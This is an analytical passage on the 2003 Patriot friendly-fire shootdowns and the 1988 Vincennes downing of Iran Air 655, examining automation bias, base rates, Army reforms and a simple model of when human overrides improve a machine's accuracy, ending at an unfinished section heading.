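The Defense Science Board had a wider assignment than Hawley's team and judged Patriot's missile defence in Iraq "a substantial success". Crews engaged all nine ballistic missiles that threatened the areas they were defending. The board counted eight of the engagements as certain successes and one as probable, and none of the missiles hurt anyone. Its three criticisms concerned IFF, the sharing of information between air defence units, and the way the Army operated Patriot.

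Mode IV, the encrypted IFF mode, had "performed very poorly". The board said many training exercises had already shown this, and it was puzzled that the problem had never received enough support to be fixed properly. If friendly aircraft often fail to answer a query, a missing answer is weak evidence of an enemy. Patriot's software still used the missing answer in classifying the Tornado, and the crew had no better evidence.

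People also tended to assume that Patriot batteries, radar aircraft and Aegis ships routinely exchanged data and matched their tracks. The board found that these systems lacked the communication links and the ability to match tracks.

The remaining criticism was that the Army had set up Patriot and trained its crews to trust the software in a way that suited a heavy missile attack better than the war in Iraq. The board wanted operators to have more involvement and control, which would mean changing the software, displays and training.

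Only this last criticism is about trust. Even a very sceptical operator would still have faced the other two problems, with friendly aircraft that did not answer and no one outside the battery who could easily identify them. Scepticism helps an operator who has some way of checking, but the crew of the isolated battery that shot down the Tornado could do little to check except wait.

### Two errors in 41,000 sorties

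American crews mistakenly shot down two allied aircraft during about 41,000 coalition sorties, or about 0.005 per cent of sorties. But they engaged only eleven targets, the two aircraft and nine missiles, so 18 per cent of their engagements were wrong.

The gap between the figures comes from the base rate, which is how common real targets are among everything the radar sees. In 2003 there were 41,000 friendly sorties (*N*) and 9 real missiles that crews engaged (*M*), a ratio of more than 4,000 to one. If *r* is the chance that a friendly sortie ends in a mistaken engagement, the expected share of wrong engagements is roughly *rN* / (*rN* + *M*). The table uses these values of *N* and *M*.

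| Chance of a mistaken engagement per friendly sortie | Expected mistaken engagements | Share of engagements that are wrong |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 41 | 82% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 4.1 | 31% |
| 1 in 20,500 (as in 2003) | 2 | 18% |
| 1 in 100,000 | 0.4 | 4% |
| 1 in 1,000,000 | 0.04 | 0.5% |

Over Iraq, almost a third of a classifier's shots would have been at friendly aircraft even if it made only one serious mistake in ten thousand flights, a rate that would please most engineers. That share also depends on how many enemy missiles the crews engage. If they had engaged 200 Iraqi missiles and the same two errors had occurred, only about one engagement in a hundred would have been wrong, but the same three airmen would have died.

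Ten of the eleven engagements were against supposed ballistic missiles, nine of which were real. The other was against a supposed anti-radiation missile. Aircraft usually launch such missiles, and no Iraqi aircraft flew during the war, so there were probably no hostile ones. The only anti-radiation missile known to have hit a Patriot battery came from an American F-16. With a base rate close to zero, practically every warning of this type would be false, however good the software was. The crew could not have known on the fourth day of the war that the Iraqi air force would stay on the ground, but whoever set the software's criteria might have allowed for the possibility.

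A single sortie could create several chances for error, because several batteries could see the same aircraft and each battery's computer classified it separately. The Defense Science Board counted up to 40 American batteries and 22 from four allied countries, and so arrived at millions of possible observations. Sixty batteries and 41,000 flights give about 2.5 million possible pairings. If all of them had happened, two shootdowns would mean one error in about 1.2 million observations. The true number of pairings was lower because no flight passed within range of every battery, but a computer can classify the same aircraft more than once as its path changes, which adds chances for error.

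The exact rate per observation is therefore unknown, but it must have been far lower than one in 20,500. Software that looks almost perfect when an engineer measures its error rate per classification can still shoot down friendly aircraft in a month of war. Adding batteries also creates more chances for error, even if the number of enemy missiles stays the same.

Two events are too few to estimate these rates precisely. Standard statistical limits for a count of two would allow a true rate anywhere between about one in 170,000 sorties and one in 5,700. The errors were also not independent, since interference or a bad position can produce several false tracks together, as apparently happened when fifteen appeared at once on Echo Battery's screens.

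The 18 per cent also includes only the false tracks at which crews fired. Riggs's sources described at least seventeen others that ended without a launch: Echo Battery's fifteen, Alpha Battery's one, and one in Kuwait that a Raytheon employee recognised in time. If the sources were right, only about a third of the missile symbols in these accounts stood for real missiles. That proportion depends heavily on the single burst of fifteen, and the accounts are not a complete count. But they show that crews and officers sometimes doubted the system, so Vane's phrase "absolute trust" is too strong for the whole force.

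Rare errors are also very hard to find before a war. To be 95 per cent confident that the rate was no worse than in 2003, testers would need to watch about 61,000 friendly flights without a single mistaken engagement. Nobody could fly that many for a test, so the testing has to be done mostly by simulation. In its report for 2006, three years after the shootdowns, DOT&E noted that the Army had only one suitable simulator, which connects artificial targets to real Patriot equipment, and could not evaluate a whole battalion robustly until it had a second. The Army planned to use the two together to load the system with realistic numbers of targets, including friendly aircraft.

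### Whether blaming trust excuses the designers

Blaming automation bias suits the people who built Patriot, because it puts the fault with crews who trusted the system too much. Guy Shields, a spokesman for Raytheon, told SpaceNews that the Defense Science Board had validated that Patriot performed as designed. That may be literally true, but the Royal Air Force's board objected to the design itself, under which the Tornado met the criteria for an anti-radiation missile.

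Hawley warned against blaming the operators too much, since they had done what the Army trained them to do and what its culture rewarded. He traced their errors to decisions that concept developers, software engineers, procedure writers, trainers and commanders had made years earlier.

Hawley's criticism included his own profession. After the shootdowns, an Army official asked him how twenty years of human-factors work on Patriot had missed these problems, so his team reviewed the assessments and test reports. The specialists had mostly examined controls and symbols and collected users' opinions through questionnaires. None of the available documents discussed whether operators could supervise the system effectively. When tests did reveal human problems, people tended to dismiss them as isolated training matters to fix later, and mostly didn't fix them. The documents also didn't mention the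 Vincennes shootdown or the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear power station, although human-factors specialists had discussed both widely. The Vincennes had given the Army a published example of operators losing control of an automated air defence system fifteen years before the war in Iraq.

This reply answers the charge of unfairness to the crews, but part of the objection remains. In the laboratory's model, the designers' choices lead to the accident through automation bias, which is a human failing, and readers who see a human failing tend to propose training as the cure. Much of Hawley's own effort after 2004 went into training. If the crew lacked the information or the time to catch the error, more training would not have helped them much.

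By 2017 Hawley had moved some way towards this conclusion. He wrote that people are very bad at the vigilance that supervisory control requires, and that he no longer knew what "adequately trained" would mean for it. He thought it was in many respects unreasonable to expect people to supervise a complex automated system reliably. He also criticized the official requirement for "positive human control", which nobody had clearly defined and in practice could mean "a warm body" at the console. He argued that an automated system with a badly trained crew is in effect fully automated.

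### What the Army changed

The most drastic change came during the war. After the F-18 was lost, the Air Force withdrew all authority to engage from Patriot units, including the right to fire in self-defence that the crew had used against the Tornado. From then on, a battery could fire only with specific permission from the Air Force's controlling authority. Hawley thought this effectively removed Patriot from the fight, because a ballistic missile often arrives before anyone can obtain permission. Crews launched no more missiles during the war, and luckily there were no more Iraqi ballistic missiles to stop. The restriction protected pilots, but because no missile attack tested it, the outcome is weak evidence about whether it was worth the risk. Hawley reported in 2017 that similar restrictions were still in force.

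Engineers also made a smaller change to address the problem that arose when the tactical director's order to ready the launchers released a missile. They added a feature called Weapon Safe, which Hawley described in Armed Forces Journal. It requires operators to consent explicitly before the system engages a track, as at level 5 of Sheridan and Verplank's scale, so their decision applies to the target instead of the launcher. Somebody in the battery that fired at the Tornado probably authorised the shot, in which case the feature could not have helped that crew.

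The Army's largest package of repairs was a software version called Post-Deployment Build 6 (PDB-6). Alongside the software corrections, the Army tried out a new Fire Coordination Center in the battalion command post. A larger team with a better picture was meant to take over the decision to fire, which the Army now believed "two people inside a van" could no longer manage. Hawley compares the new center with the combat information center of an Aegis cruiser. The comparison is slightly uncomfortable because the crew of the Vincennes had plenty of people and information in that room and still misidentified an airliner. The larger team would also need to decide quickly. Hawley puts the time available in the Tornado case at less than ten seconds, though the Royal Air Force's board put it at about a minute.

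Instructors also began to include incidents like those of 2003 in training, and taught crews to question the system's classifications by calling up data that might confirm or contradict them. Hawley thought that accepting Patriot could be wrong was perhaps the most important reform. But the courses did not become much longer, and most of the new material was added to old curricula.

Hawley's team wanted more ambitious training. With the air defence school, they ran a demonstration in which expert operators coached soldiers from an operational Patriot unit through hard cases and gave them feedback. Hawley reported good results. Units could afterwards buy the extra training equipment, but the Army did little to adopt the teaching method, which the team had considered the important part. Hawley also cites research suggesting that an operator needs several years of full-time work to become merely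 competent, and Army personnel rules kept moving people on before then.

### The errors in later tests

In 2006 a Patriot unit tested PDB-6 in the field. The unit had prepared for months and completed its training events, but had not reached the required standard. Hawley, an evaluator, reported that fratricides like those in Iraq were "still all-too-frequent" during the test, as were the conditions that lead to them, such as dropped or wrongly matched tracks and lost network connections.

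This result is worrying but hard to interpret. The unit was badly prepared, so nobody could tell how much the software and the crews each contributed to the errors. Test staff also rewrote some events to work around the crews' weaknesses, which may have made the system look better than it was. Hawley says that his team came under "enormous pressure" to support releasing PDB-6 on the promise of later repairs, and that the request for release mostly ignored the human problems.

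Hawley gives a bureaucratic reason why such problems last. When a test exposed a fault in the equipment, Army rules required the programme manager to produce a plan for correcting it, and an independent evaluator monitored progress. When a test exposed a fault in training, the evaluator could report it to the commands responsible but could not make them respond. He also complained that the main testing came at the end of development, when a redesign was no longer affordable. GAO, the audit office of the US Congress, has since pressed the Pentagon to involve testers earlier, test repeatedly and keep consulting users. The Pentagon agreed fully with seven of its thirteen recommendations, agreed partly with five and rejected one.

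DOT&E continued to report training problems over the next decade. In its report for 2007, it found that PDB-6 had increased the workload of some operators and that some Patriot tasks needed more expertise than the Army's training standard provided. In 2014 DOT&E wrote that no money was available to correct the training and that management had decided to accept the risk to the coming operational test. In 2016 it listed training among the uncorrected problems that could degrade the performance of the next version, PDB-8. Soldiers testing PDB-8 successfully engaged all five of their targets, but DOT&E still found in its report for 2017 that training "remained inadequate" for complex engagements. It had made the same finding in the tests of the three preceding versions, PDB-6, PDB-6.5 and PDB-7.

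DOT&E's public complaint about inadequate training for complex engagements is broader than fratricide, and its wording does not equate the two. Hawley connected them in 2017, writing that incidents like those in Iraq still occurred during operational tests of new software, particularly when events departed from the script and operators met unfamiliar situations. Intercepting five test targets shows that the equipment works and that the crew can operate it, but a test in which every target is hostile does not measure the crew's ability to recognise a target it should leave alone.

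### Patriot crews in 2025 and 2026

Recent public reports cover equipment in more detail than crews. In its reporting for 2025, DOT&E described a new radar, LTAMDS, that will watch in all directions at once and share its data through a command system linking the Army's air defence units. The Defense Science Board had found this kind of common picture missing in 2003, and it could help an isolated crew recognise a friendly aircraft. DOT&E completed its assessment of the radar in April 2025, but the assessment is classified, so outsiders cannot use it to judge how well crews use the new picture or how often they now run Patriot in automatic mode. The Army planned further operational testing in 2026.

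The kind of war has also changed. *U.S. Army Needs New Strategy, Improved Command For Air Defenses*, published by Aviation Week in 2026, reports that Army air defenders are in the largest air and missile defence fight in American history and that their strategy is being revised as a result. Hawley has always accepted that people cannot personally approve every shot in a mass missile attack, and that trusting the machine too little would then be as dangerous as trusting it too much. A heavier attack strengthens the case for automatic mode, because more of the missile symbols on a crew's screen are real. But a friendly aircraft that the software has mislabelled is no safer, and the crew has less time to notice the error.

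## Whether the two failures were opposites

After the Patriot shootdowns, the Army taught its crews to question the system's classifications. Fifteen years earlier, Fogarty had found that a captain who relied on Aegis data alone might not have fired at Flight 655. The Army's training seems to call for less reliance on the machine and Fogarty's finding for more, so the failures can look like opposites. The table lists the two Patriot losses separately because they went wrong in different ways.

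| | Flight 655, 1988 | Tornado, 2003 | F-18, 2003 |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the system held | Correct altitude, course, speed and Mode III code, with no aircraft type of its own | A real aircraft, classified as an anti-radiation missile | A ballistic missile, either a false track or the F-18 itself misclassified |
| What the crew believed | An Iranian F-14 was descending towards the ship | A missile was heading for their radar | A ballistic missile was heading for Echo Battery |
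| Who initiated the shot | The captain, by turning a key, after his superior had agreed | The battery's crew, under the self-defence rule | In Hawley's account, nobody knowingly; an order to ready the launchers released the missile |
| Time available | About 3 minutes 40 seconds from the captain's first warning to his decision | About a minute (Royal Air Force board) or under ten seconds (Hawley) | Unknown before the launch, under ten seconds after it |
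| Training | Little practice with airliners; the air defence coordinator had not fully qualified | Fixed drills, with little practice in judging doubtful tracks | The same drills, and no means of rehearsing false tracks |
| What people trusted | Colleagues' spoken reports | The classification, which a missing IFF reply seemed to confirm | A track that several posts displayed, although commanders were already wary |
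| What might have exposed the mistake | Two altitude readings at a console | Waiting for the software to reclassify the track | The track's speed, on a separate tab |
| Remedies proposed afterwards | Altitude on the large screens, clearer voice circuits, research on stress | Narrower missile criteria, more operator control | Consent for each target, more operator control |

### The case for calling them opposites

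An officer who always trusted the machine would have seen a climbing aircraft with a civil code on the Vincennes, and might well have let it pass. At the Patriot battery he would have shot down the Tornado. An officer who always doubted the machine would have held his fire at the Patriot battery, and the Royal Air Force board thought the computer would then probably have reclassified the aircraft. On the Vincennes his doubt would have been useless or worse, because the readings were correct. Each rule might have prevented one shootdown but not the other, so a commander who tells every crew to trust its machine more, or less, will give some of them bad advice.

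Christi Montgomery, a US Navy commander, makes the 1988 half of this argument in *Trust in the Machine* (2019), writing that the 290 people on board the airliner might have arrived unharmed if the Vincennes crew had relied on the machine. Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita (2024), researchers at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, make the psychological version of the argument in *AI Safety and Automation Bias*. They class the Patriot shootdowns as errors of commission, in which a person follows a machine's wrong directions, and describe the Vincennes as a case of "a bias against the automation".

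The Cove's *10 Lessons Learnt*, an article on the Australian Army's professional website, goes further and suggests that Aegis in automatic mode might have treated Flight 655 as friendly. That would have depended on the conditions the crew had loaded, and the article gives no evidence about them, so the suggestion adds little to the case. The contrast between the two fixed rules is much stronger, and it holds for the Tornado even if every other comparison fails.

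### Measurements and labels

Aegis supplied only measurements in 1988, while Patriot's software also labelled the object in 2003, so the contrast between a machine that was right and a machine that was wrong compares machines that did different jobs. A military expert quoted in the Los Angeles Times' *Beyond Visual Range*, published in the month of the shootdown, described Aegis as entirely automatic except for identification, which people did. Kahn and colleagues mistakenly write that Aegis identified the aircraft as civilian. Operators supplied both identities the track carried, "unknown assumed enemy" and then "F-14", so the crew had no recommendation from Aegis to reject.

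Patriot's measurements of the Tornado were probably right too, since none of the inquiries suggested that the radar had got the aircraft's position or descent wrong. The fault lay in classification criteria so broad that a descending aircraft with a silent transponder counted as a missile. Flight 655 and the Tornado were therefore similar, because radar measured both correctly before a sailor mislabeled the first and software mislabeled the second. The F-18 may be an exception, because the track itself may have been false.

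If the trouble lay in the label, crews of both systems could follow the same advice and check the measurements behind it. On the Vincennes this meant reading the altitude at a console, and at Alpha Battery, officers who examined the flight data did hold their fire. The advice would have helped less with the Tornado, because its measurements fitted the criteria and the Patriot crew had perhaps a minute to decide. It therefore doesn't completely remove the contrast between the two failures, but it is more useful than advice about how much to trust a system in general.

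### What the crews thought they were doing

Overriding a machine, in the ordinary sense, requires knowing what it shows and deciding against it. The men who reported a descent on the Vincennes thought they were passing on the system's data. Time reports that five sailors at five screens said they had seen the airliner descending, slightly more than the inquiry counted. The officer beside Rogers didn't look at his read-out. These were failures to read and check, and they are poor evidence of a bias against automation, which would require someone to have thought the machine unreliable. The mix-up over track numbers, if it happened, was not distrust of the machine either.

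P. W. Singer (2009), who writes about military technology, argued instead in *Robots at War* that the Vincennes crew trusted the computer too much in 1988, and that the Patriot shootdowns repeated "much the same scenario". According to Brookings' *In the Loop*, the computer displayed an icon that made the airliner look like an F-14, and the crew believed the icon over the hard data.

Singer got some details wrong. A crew member had attached the F-14 label, and although Singer wrote that nobody in the command crew challenged the identification, one officer had jumped up and said "possible COMAIR". But he noticed something the "opposites" reading leaves out. Once the label was on the large screen, it appeared beside the radar's own measurements, and people who hadn't seen a colleague type it had little reason to treat it as a guess. General Crist thought the announcement of an F-14 had come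 to be treated as an authoritative identification in much the same way. Carlson, on the Sides, kept his doubts to himself because he assumed that a ship with Aegis had better information than he did. Misplaced trust in the machine therefore played a part in 1988 too, though it was mostly trust in what the operators had entered.

The F-18 shootdown is hard to fit into the other half of the contrast. If Hawley's account is right, the tactical director had presumably accepted a wrong label but never approved a shot on that basis, because he did not realise what his order would do. Commanders had already put the launchers on standby because of their doubts after the Tornado shootdown, but that added doubt did not prevent White's death. If Central Command was right that the staff meant to fire, the case is an ordinary wrong acceptance. The published evidence is not enough to establish which account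 is correct.

### Three false alarms

In all three cases a crew shot at an aircraft that was no threat to them. The opposite error is to miss a real attack, as the USS Stark's officers had recently done when the Vincennes fired. *Iran Air Flight 655 and the USS Vincennes* (Rochlin, 1990) distinguishes overlooking or misunderstanding available information, as on the Stark, from accepting misleading information or projecting outside beliefs onto a situation, as on the Vincennes. The paper came out thirteen years before the Patriot shootdowns, but by its classification the Patriot crews who accepted a false report of a missile belong with the Vincennes's crew, and the opposite case is the Stark.

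A navy or army that wants fewer false alarms can therefore demand more evidence before firing, whoever or whatever supplied the label, but this raises the risk of absorbing an attack. Both services had leaned towards shooting. The U.S. Naval Institute's *Friend or Foe* (1989) noted that the burden of proof had for years rested with the aircraft, and that one that failed to prove itself friendly would almost certainly be treated as hostile. Flight 655 did not answer its warnings and the Tornado did not answer an IFF query, and under this presumption both silences counted as evidence that the aircraft was hostile. The F-18 fits less well, since it was taken for a ballistic missile, which a crew does not expect to answer.

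The crews were also alike in how they checked their first impression. In each case, some of what looked like separate pieces of evidence came from the same source. This was probably true of the Vincennes crew's shared memories, and it was true of the Tornado's missing IFF reply and the F-18's calculated launch and impact points. A crew under time pressure is unlikely to ask whether its evidence is independent, and neither system's display made the shared sources easy to see.

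Even if the two failures were not opposites, they differed in how much of the error the crew could have corrected. The Vincennes crew had independent evidence in the same room, some of it on the read-outs in front of the men who needed it, and more than three minutes to use it. The Patriot crew that shot down the Tornado had no data link and perhaps a minute to act. Brookings' *Understanding the Errors Introduced by Military AI Applications* judges that automation and the speed of automated action were probably enough on their own to cause that loss, though other systems might have prevented it. That is not a plausible explanation for the loss of Flight 655.

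### Army and Navy habits

Kahn and colleagues offer the only explanation discussed here that needs the failures to be opposites. They start from the fact that Aegis and Patriot give their crews nearly the same options. A crew can identify tracks by hand or leave this to the system, and can have the system either present targets for approval or fire unless someone stops it. The Army and Navy used these options differently. Army guidance from 2002 made automatic engagement Patriot's default, training relied on rote drills, and Patriot's reputation from 1991 encouraged trust in the system. The Navy had several qualified sailors take part in identifying a track, and its training material put responsibility on the people at the consoles. Kahn and colleagues call the Army's practice a bias towards the system and the Navy's a bias towards the human.

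Montgomery provides more evidence of the split. In the late 1960s the Pentagon considered merging the Army's and Navy's air defence projects, but decided that complete commonality was impractical, and the projects stayed separate. Today a keyed switch on an Aegis ship can disable the missile launchers, and Navy practice keeps a person between detection and firing. Combat systems operators told Montgomery that the commanding officer decides whether to fire. They also didn't trust Aegis to fire by itself, partly because they didn't fully understand how the conditions they loaded into it would interact.

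But this evidence comes from after the shootdown. The Navy manual that Kahn and colleagues quote dates from 1991, and Montgomery did her interviews for a paper finished in 2019. The Navy may have become wary because of the Vincennes. Evidence from 1988, such as Carlson's deference, suggests that officers thought very highly of Aegis. The manual's scepticism would also not have protected many airliners. It warns that the IFF equipment may be faulty and recommends sending aircraft to look at the contact. But if time is short and the correct reply does not come, it concludes, "we must assume that the contact is an enemy".

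The difference also has a plainer explanation than culture, which is that each service may have chosen the arrangement that suited its job. As Montgomery points out, Patriot crews in 2003 were fighting a war against a known and narrow kind of threat. An Aegis captain may face many kinds, in places where one mistaken launch could have grave consequences between states. I think the comparison by Kahn and colleagues still establishes a smaller but important point, that the technology did not determine how much a person would do. Two services with similar options made different choices, and neither choice prevented a disaster.

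### Software built without its users

In *Machine Failing* (2024), Jeffrey Ding, a political scientist at George Washington University, traces the cause to how the Pentagon bought its software years earlier. He blames the "waterfall" method, in which officials fix the requirements at the start, contractors design and build to them, and users have little influence until near the end. By then a confusing display is expensive to change, and nobody has had much chance to learn how crews will really use the system.

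Ding's best witness on Aegis is Matt Jaffe, an engineer who worked for its main contractor, RCA, in the mid-1970s and had served in Vietnam on ships with similar equipment. Jaffe told Ding that he had fought, to the point of screaming at his boss, for a display of how fast an aircraft was climbing or descending. He also said that the Navy responded to RCA's requirements document with a single meeting of a few hours, which he thought was no way to design the part of a system that people have to use. After the shootdown, Admiral Crowe asked for the large screens to mark tracks as ascending or descending, which is close to what Jaffe says he had wanted more than a decade earlier.

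Ding also cites a report by congressional auditors on the testing of Aegis and other weapons. The auditors did their interviews before the shootdown, so hindsight could not have shaped the answers. They found that Aegis crews could work out the rough direction, timing and type of the test threats in advance. Such tests would have taught the Navy little about how a crew would handle an ambiguous aircraft in the middle of another fight.

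For Patriot, Ding relies heavily on Hawley, who calls the same process an "irreversible waterfall". Hawley told him about an early Patriot interface so sensitive that an insect "could land on it even and change the settings." The Army fielded it anyway because it had already spent the money. Operational testers had also found that Patriot could mistake aircraft for anti-radiation missiles, the error that killed the Tornado's crew, but nobody had fixed the problem or covered it in operators' training.

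If Ding is right, the contrast between the crews matters less than the fact that both had to compensate for their software. The Vincennes's operators had to work out from successive altitude readings whether an aircraft was climbing, and the Patriot operators had to make up for weaknesses they had not learned about. The objection is that the military bought a great deal of software this way, and most of it never led to a shootdown. Ding chose three accidents and one success, a flight-planning tool that the Air Force used in the evacuation of Kabul in 2021. Its developers repaired it within 12 hours with help from users, but it was not a weapon, and Ding acknowledges that one mission proves little about safety over years.

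Jaffe's story is also weaker than it first appears. He was recalling it in 2023, and he granted that RCA's managers had reasonable objections. Display space was limited, operators could be overloaded with information, and the shape of the radar's beam could distort the calculation. His supervisor said that the Navy had never asked for the feature. More consultation might have produced the same display, particularly if the Navy had sent senior officers who had never operated such systems, as Jaffe says it did. Ding's argument explains well why the mistakes were easy to make, but not why the crews of the Sides and Alpha Battery avoided them with equipment from the same military bureaucracy.

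### Organisation and complexity

Rochlin thought the fault lay in how the Vincennes's crew worked together. During realistic exercises aboard American aircraft carriers, he and his colleagues had watched tactical action officers draw on many sources and keep the whole situation in their heads, which sailors call "having the bubble". On the Vincennes, Rochlin argued, that officer had become one more source of information, and the captain had authority over a decision he was in no position to judge expertly. Crist's criticism of the ship's staffing supports this view, as does the fact that nobody in the room compared the reported dive with the correct altitudes in the warnings.

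Rochlin also rejected the Navy's defence that Aegis had worked correctly, calling it "perhaps the most misleading statement of all". He reasoned that battle is always stressful, so a ship whose crew can't use its equipment under stress has failed as a weapon, however well its radar performs. Raytheon's spokesman similarly defended Patriot after 2003, saying it had performed as designed. If the crew counts as part of the system, the two cases no longer contrast a correct machine with a faulty one.

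Calling both cases system failures is a useful correction, but it can be taken too far, because an engineer still has to know whether to repair the classification criteria or the altitude display. Rochlin's comparison between ships also favors his theory too much. He wrote that the Sides judged the aircraft correctly in precisely the same circumstances, but the Sides was not in a gun battle and the airliner was not heading for her. He had also never seen the carrier teams in real combat.

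A more pessimistic account draws on the sociologist Charles Perrow, who introduced the idea of a "normal accident". He argued that serious accidents are inevitable in a system whose parts interact in ways nobody can fully foresee and too quickly for anyone to step in. Hawley applies the term to the Patriot shootdowns, and it fits the F-18 case best. A probable interference fault, an automatic mode and a rule about standby launchers, itself a safety measure, were each manageable alone but combined within seconds. If Rogers was right about the reused track number, the Vincennes shootdown involved a similar combination, although the system could have alerted the crew to that change.

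The Tornado is the hardest case for this account because testers had foreseen the error. Ding makes this objection but concedes that the false tracks behind the F-18's loss would have been hard to discover during development. The theory is also of little use for predicting which mistakes a crew will make. It fits a crew that ignored a correct warning and a crew that obeyed a false one equally well, so a commander cannot use it to judge whether the next crew needs more confidence in its machine or less.

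## When a human override improves accuracy: a model and the experiments

Whether a crew should rely on its machine more or less depends on how often the machine is right, how often people catch its errors, and how often they override its correct answers. A short formula connects these three rates. Psychologists have been measuring the last two since the 1990s, mostly with students and occasionally with soldiers.

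### The accuracy formula

Suppose a machine labels every track either hostile or harmless and is right with probability *p*. A person sees each label and may reverse it. The person corrects a share *d* of the machine's errors and wrongly reverses a share *f* of its correct labels. The final answer is right if the machine was right and the person left it alone, with probability *p*(1 − *f*), or if the machine was wrong and the person corrected it, with probability (1 − *p*)*d*. Together these give

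joint accuracy = *p*(1 − *f*) + (1 − *p*)*d*

The machine alone would score *p*. The person adds (1 − *p*)*d* and takes away *pf*, so overriding helps only if

*d* / *f* > *p* / (1 − *p*)

The right-hand side is the number of correct labels the machine produces for each wrong one. For a machine that is right 99 per cent of the time, that number is 99, so a person improves accuracy only if they are more than 99 times as likely to reverse a wrong label as a right one. The table shows what happens to 10,000 tracks with such a machine and a person who catches 80 per cent of its errors.

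| | Machine alone | Person with *f* = 0.02 | Person with *f* = 0.005 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Machine errors that remain | 100 | 20 | 20 |
| Correct labels wrongly reversed | 0 | 198 | 49.5 |
| All errors | 100 | 218 | 69.5 |
| Joint accuracy | 99% | 97.82% | 99.305% |

The person in the middle column catches four errors in five and wrongly changes only one correct label in fifty, but more than doubles the number of mistakes. With *d* at 0.8, the person breaks even when *f* is about 0.008, or one correct label in 124.

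*When Does Overriding the Majority Vote Help?* (2026) applies the same accounting to overruling the most popular of several answers, and finds that overrides help when "rescues" outnumber "regressions". *When Do Humans and Machines Truly Complement Each Other?* (2026) proves a matching result for people working with algorithms. If the algorithm is more accurate than the person, and the pair keep any answer they agree on, they beat the algorithm only if more than half of the person's overrides are right. In the table, 29 per cent of the overrides are right when *f* is 0.02, and 62 per cent when it is 0.005.

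The relevant *p* is the machine's accuracy on the labels the person is checking, which can be far below its overall accuracy. Patriot's software handled nearly all friendly flights correctly, but only about a third of the missile symbols in the soldiers' accounts from 2003 represented real missiles. For an operator checking those symbols, the threshold is about one half, and even a crude check would have reduced errors.

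The formula also weights all errors equally, but a crew expecting chemical warheads would not. If letting a real missile through is *k* times as bad as firing at a friendly aircraft, the threshold for cancelling a missile symbol becomes *k* times as high. If *k* is 10, the operator would have to be about five times as likely to cancel a false symbol as a real one. That is demanding but not absurd, and much easier to meet than a ratio of 99.

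In these terms, Flight 655 was an *f* error, although the crew contradicted measurements rather than a label. In the two Patriot losses, the machine was wrong and nobody corrected it, so *d* was missing. Alpha Battery's officers made the kind of correction that was missing at Echo Battery. These cases don't show how large *d* or *f* was in either service, because nobody has published a count of all the times crews overrode their systems.

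### Requiring the person and the machine to agree

A common proposal is to let a weapon fire only if the machine and the person both judge the target hostile. This rule's effects are easier to see if we separate false alarms, in which a harmless aircraft looks hostile, from misses, in which a real attacker looks harmless.

Suppose a shot requires both the machine and the person to judge an aircraft hostile, and their errors are independent. If the machine raises a false alarm on 1 per cent of harmless aircraft and the person on 5 per cent, both will be wrong about one harmless aircraft in 2,000 (0.01 × 0.05), compared with one in 100 for the machine alone. But either can also block a shot at a real attacker. If the machine misses 2 per cent of attackers and the person 5 per cent, both will recognise only 93.1 per cent of them (0.98 × 0.95). Misses rise to 6.9 per cent, more than three times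 the machine's own rate.

The fall in wrong shots depends on the person judging independently of the machine. If the person accepts 90 per cent of the machine's false alarms, the rate of wrong shots is 0.01 × 0.9, or 0.9 per cent, barely below the machine's 1 per cent. Someone who follows the machine that closely would presumably also block fewer shots at real attackers, so the pair would have roughly the same error rates as the machine alone.

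People and machines can make the same errors even when they answer separately. In *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety* (2026), committees of three people got 62.5 per cent of AI safety questions right, and the AI model Sonnet got 65.3 per cent right. If their errors had been independent, the committees would have been wrong on 37.5 per cent of the questions that Sonnet got wrong, but the paper's figures imply that they were wrong on about 63 per cent. Some questions were presumably hard for both. A descending aircraft with a silent transponder is likewise hard for both a Patriot operator and the software, and both also see it through the same radar.

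A related rule lets the person veto an engagement but not start one. It would have prevented the Vincennes shootdown, because people started that engagement, unless the conditions loaded into Aegis would have made the airliner a target anyway. It would not have prevented either Patriot shootdown, because those crews already had a veto and did not use it. A veto is a weaker check than the explicit consent that Patriot's Weapon Safe feature requires, because in automatic mode the system fires unless the crew objects. The rule would also leave a captain unable to engage an attacker that his computer had missed.

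### Students who were told the aid could be wrong

The best laboratory evidence on how people supervise a fallible machine comes from *Automation*, Linda Skitka's report to NASA on experiments she developed with the psychologist Kathleen Mosier. In one, 80 students flew a simulated aircraft on a computer screen. They kept a marker on a moving target with a joystick, pressed a button whenever they passed a point on a map, and watched four gauges. Half of them had a monitoring aid that announced events and told them what to do. Each student faced 100 events. The aid failed to announce six that needed a response and gave wrong instructions for six others, so it was right 88 per cent of the time. Skitka told the students that the aid could fail and that the gauges and the map were always accurate.

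The students without the aid missed an average of 0.18 of the six events that the aid failed to announce, while those with the aid missed 2.44. Skitka calls these errors of omission, in which people fail to act because the machine has not prompted them. The students with the aid also followed an average of 3.92 of its six wrong instructions, although they could have caught each one by glancing at the gauges or the map. Only one student followed none of the six, and nearly a quarter followed all of them.

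These results fit the formula exactly. On the 88 events where the aid was right, students acted correctly on 83.03, so *f* was about 0.056. On the 12 where it failed, they averaged 5.64 correct responses, so *d* was 0.47. The ratio of *d* to *f* is about 8.3, above the threshold of 7.3 for an aid that is right 88 per cent of the time, so the students should have done slightly better than the aid. They did, with 88.67 correct responses out of 100. The aid clearly improved the students' performance, since those without it scored 83.68, but the students added less than one percentage point to the aid's own accuracy.

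The students had little blind faith in the aid, but they still didn't check it. They estimated that about 82 per cent of its instructions were correct, when the true figure was 94. Students who felt that the aid had taken over responsibility for watching the gauges and the map made more errors of both kinds.

Another of Skitka's experiments tested remedies for automation bias on 144 students, who worked either alone or in pairs. Adding a second person made no significant difference, although both members of a pair were responsible for monitoring. Adding the word "Verify" to every on-screen instruction or telling students that they must verify made no difference either. Only teaching them about automation bias helped, cutting the number of wrong instructions they followed from 3.84 to 2.59 out of six, but it did not reduce errors of omission. Pairs of students are a poor model of a trained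 crew, and Skitka also gave the second student multiplication problems to do. Still, the result gives reason to doubt that a larger team, such as the one in the Army's Fire Coordination Center, will catch more errors simply because more people are present.

Professional experience may not remove the problem either. Mosier, Skitka and Heers put airline pilots through simulated flights with similar failures. Attempts to make the pilots feel accountable had no significant effect on their performance, but pilots who already felt accountable checked the automation more and made fewer errors. The researchers noticed this only afterwards, and careful pilots may simply be more likely to feel accountable. The pilots also tended to "remember" seeing cues they would have expected but that had not been there.

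### Soldiers and identification aids

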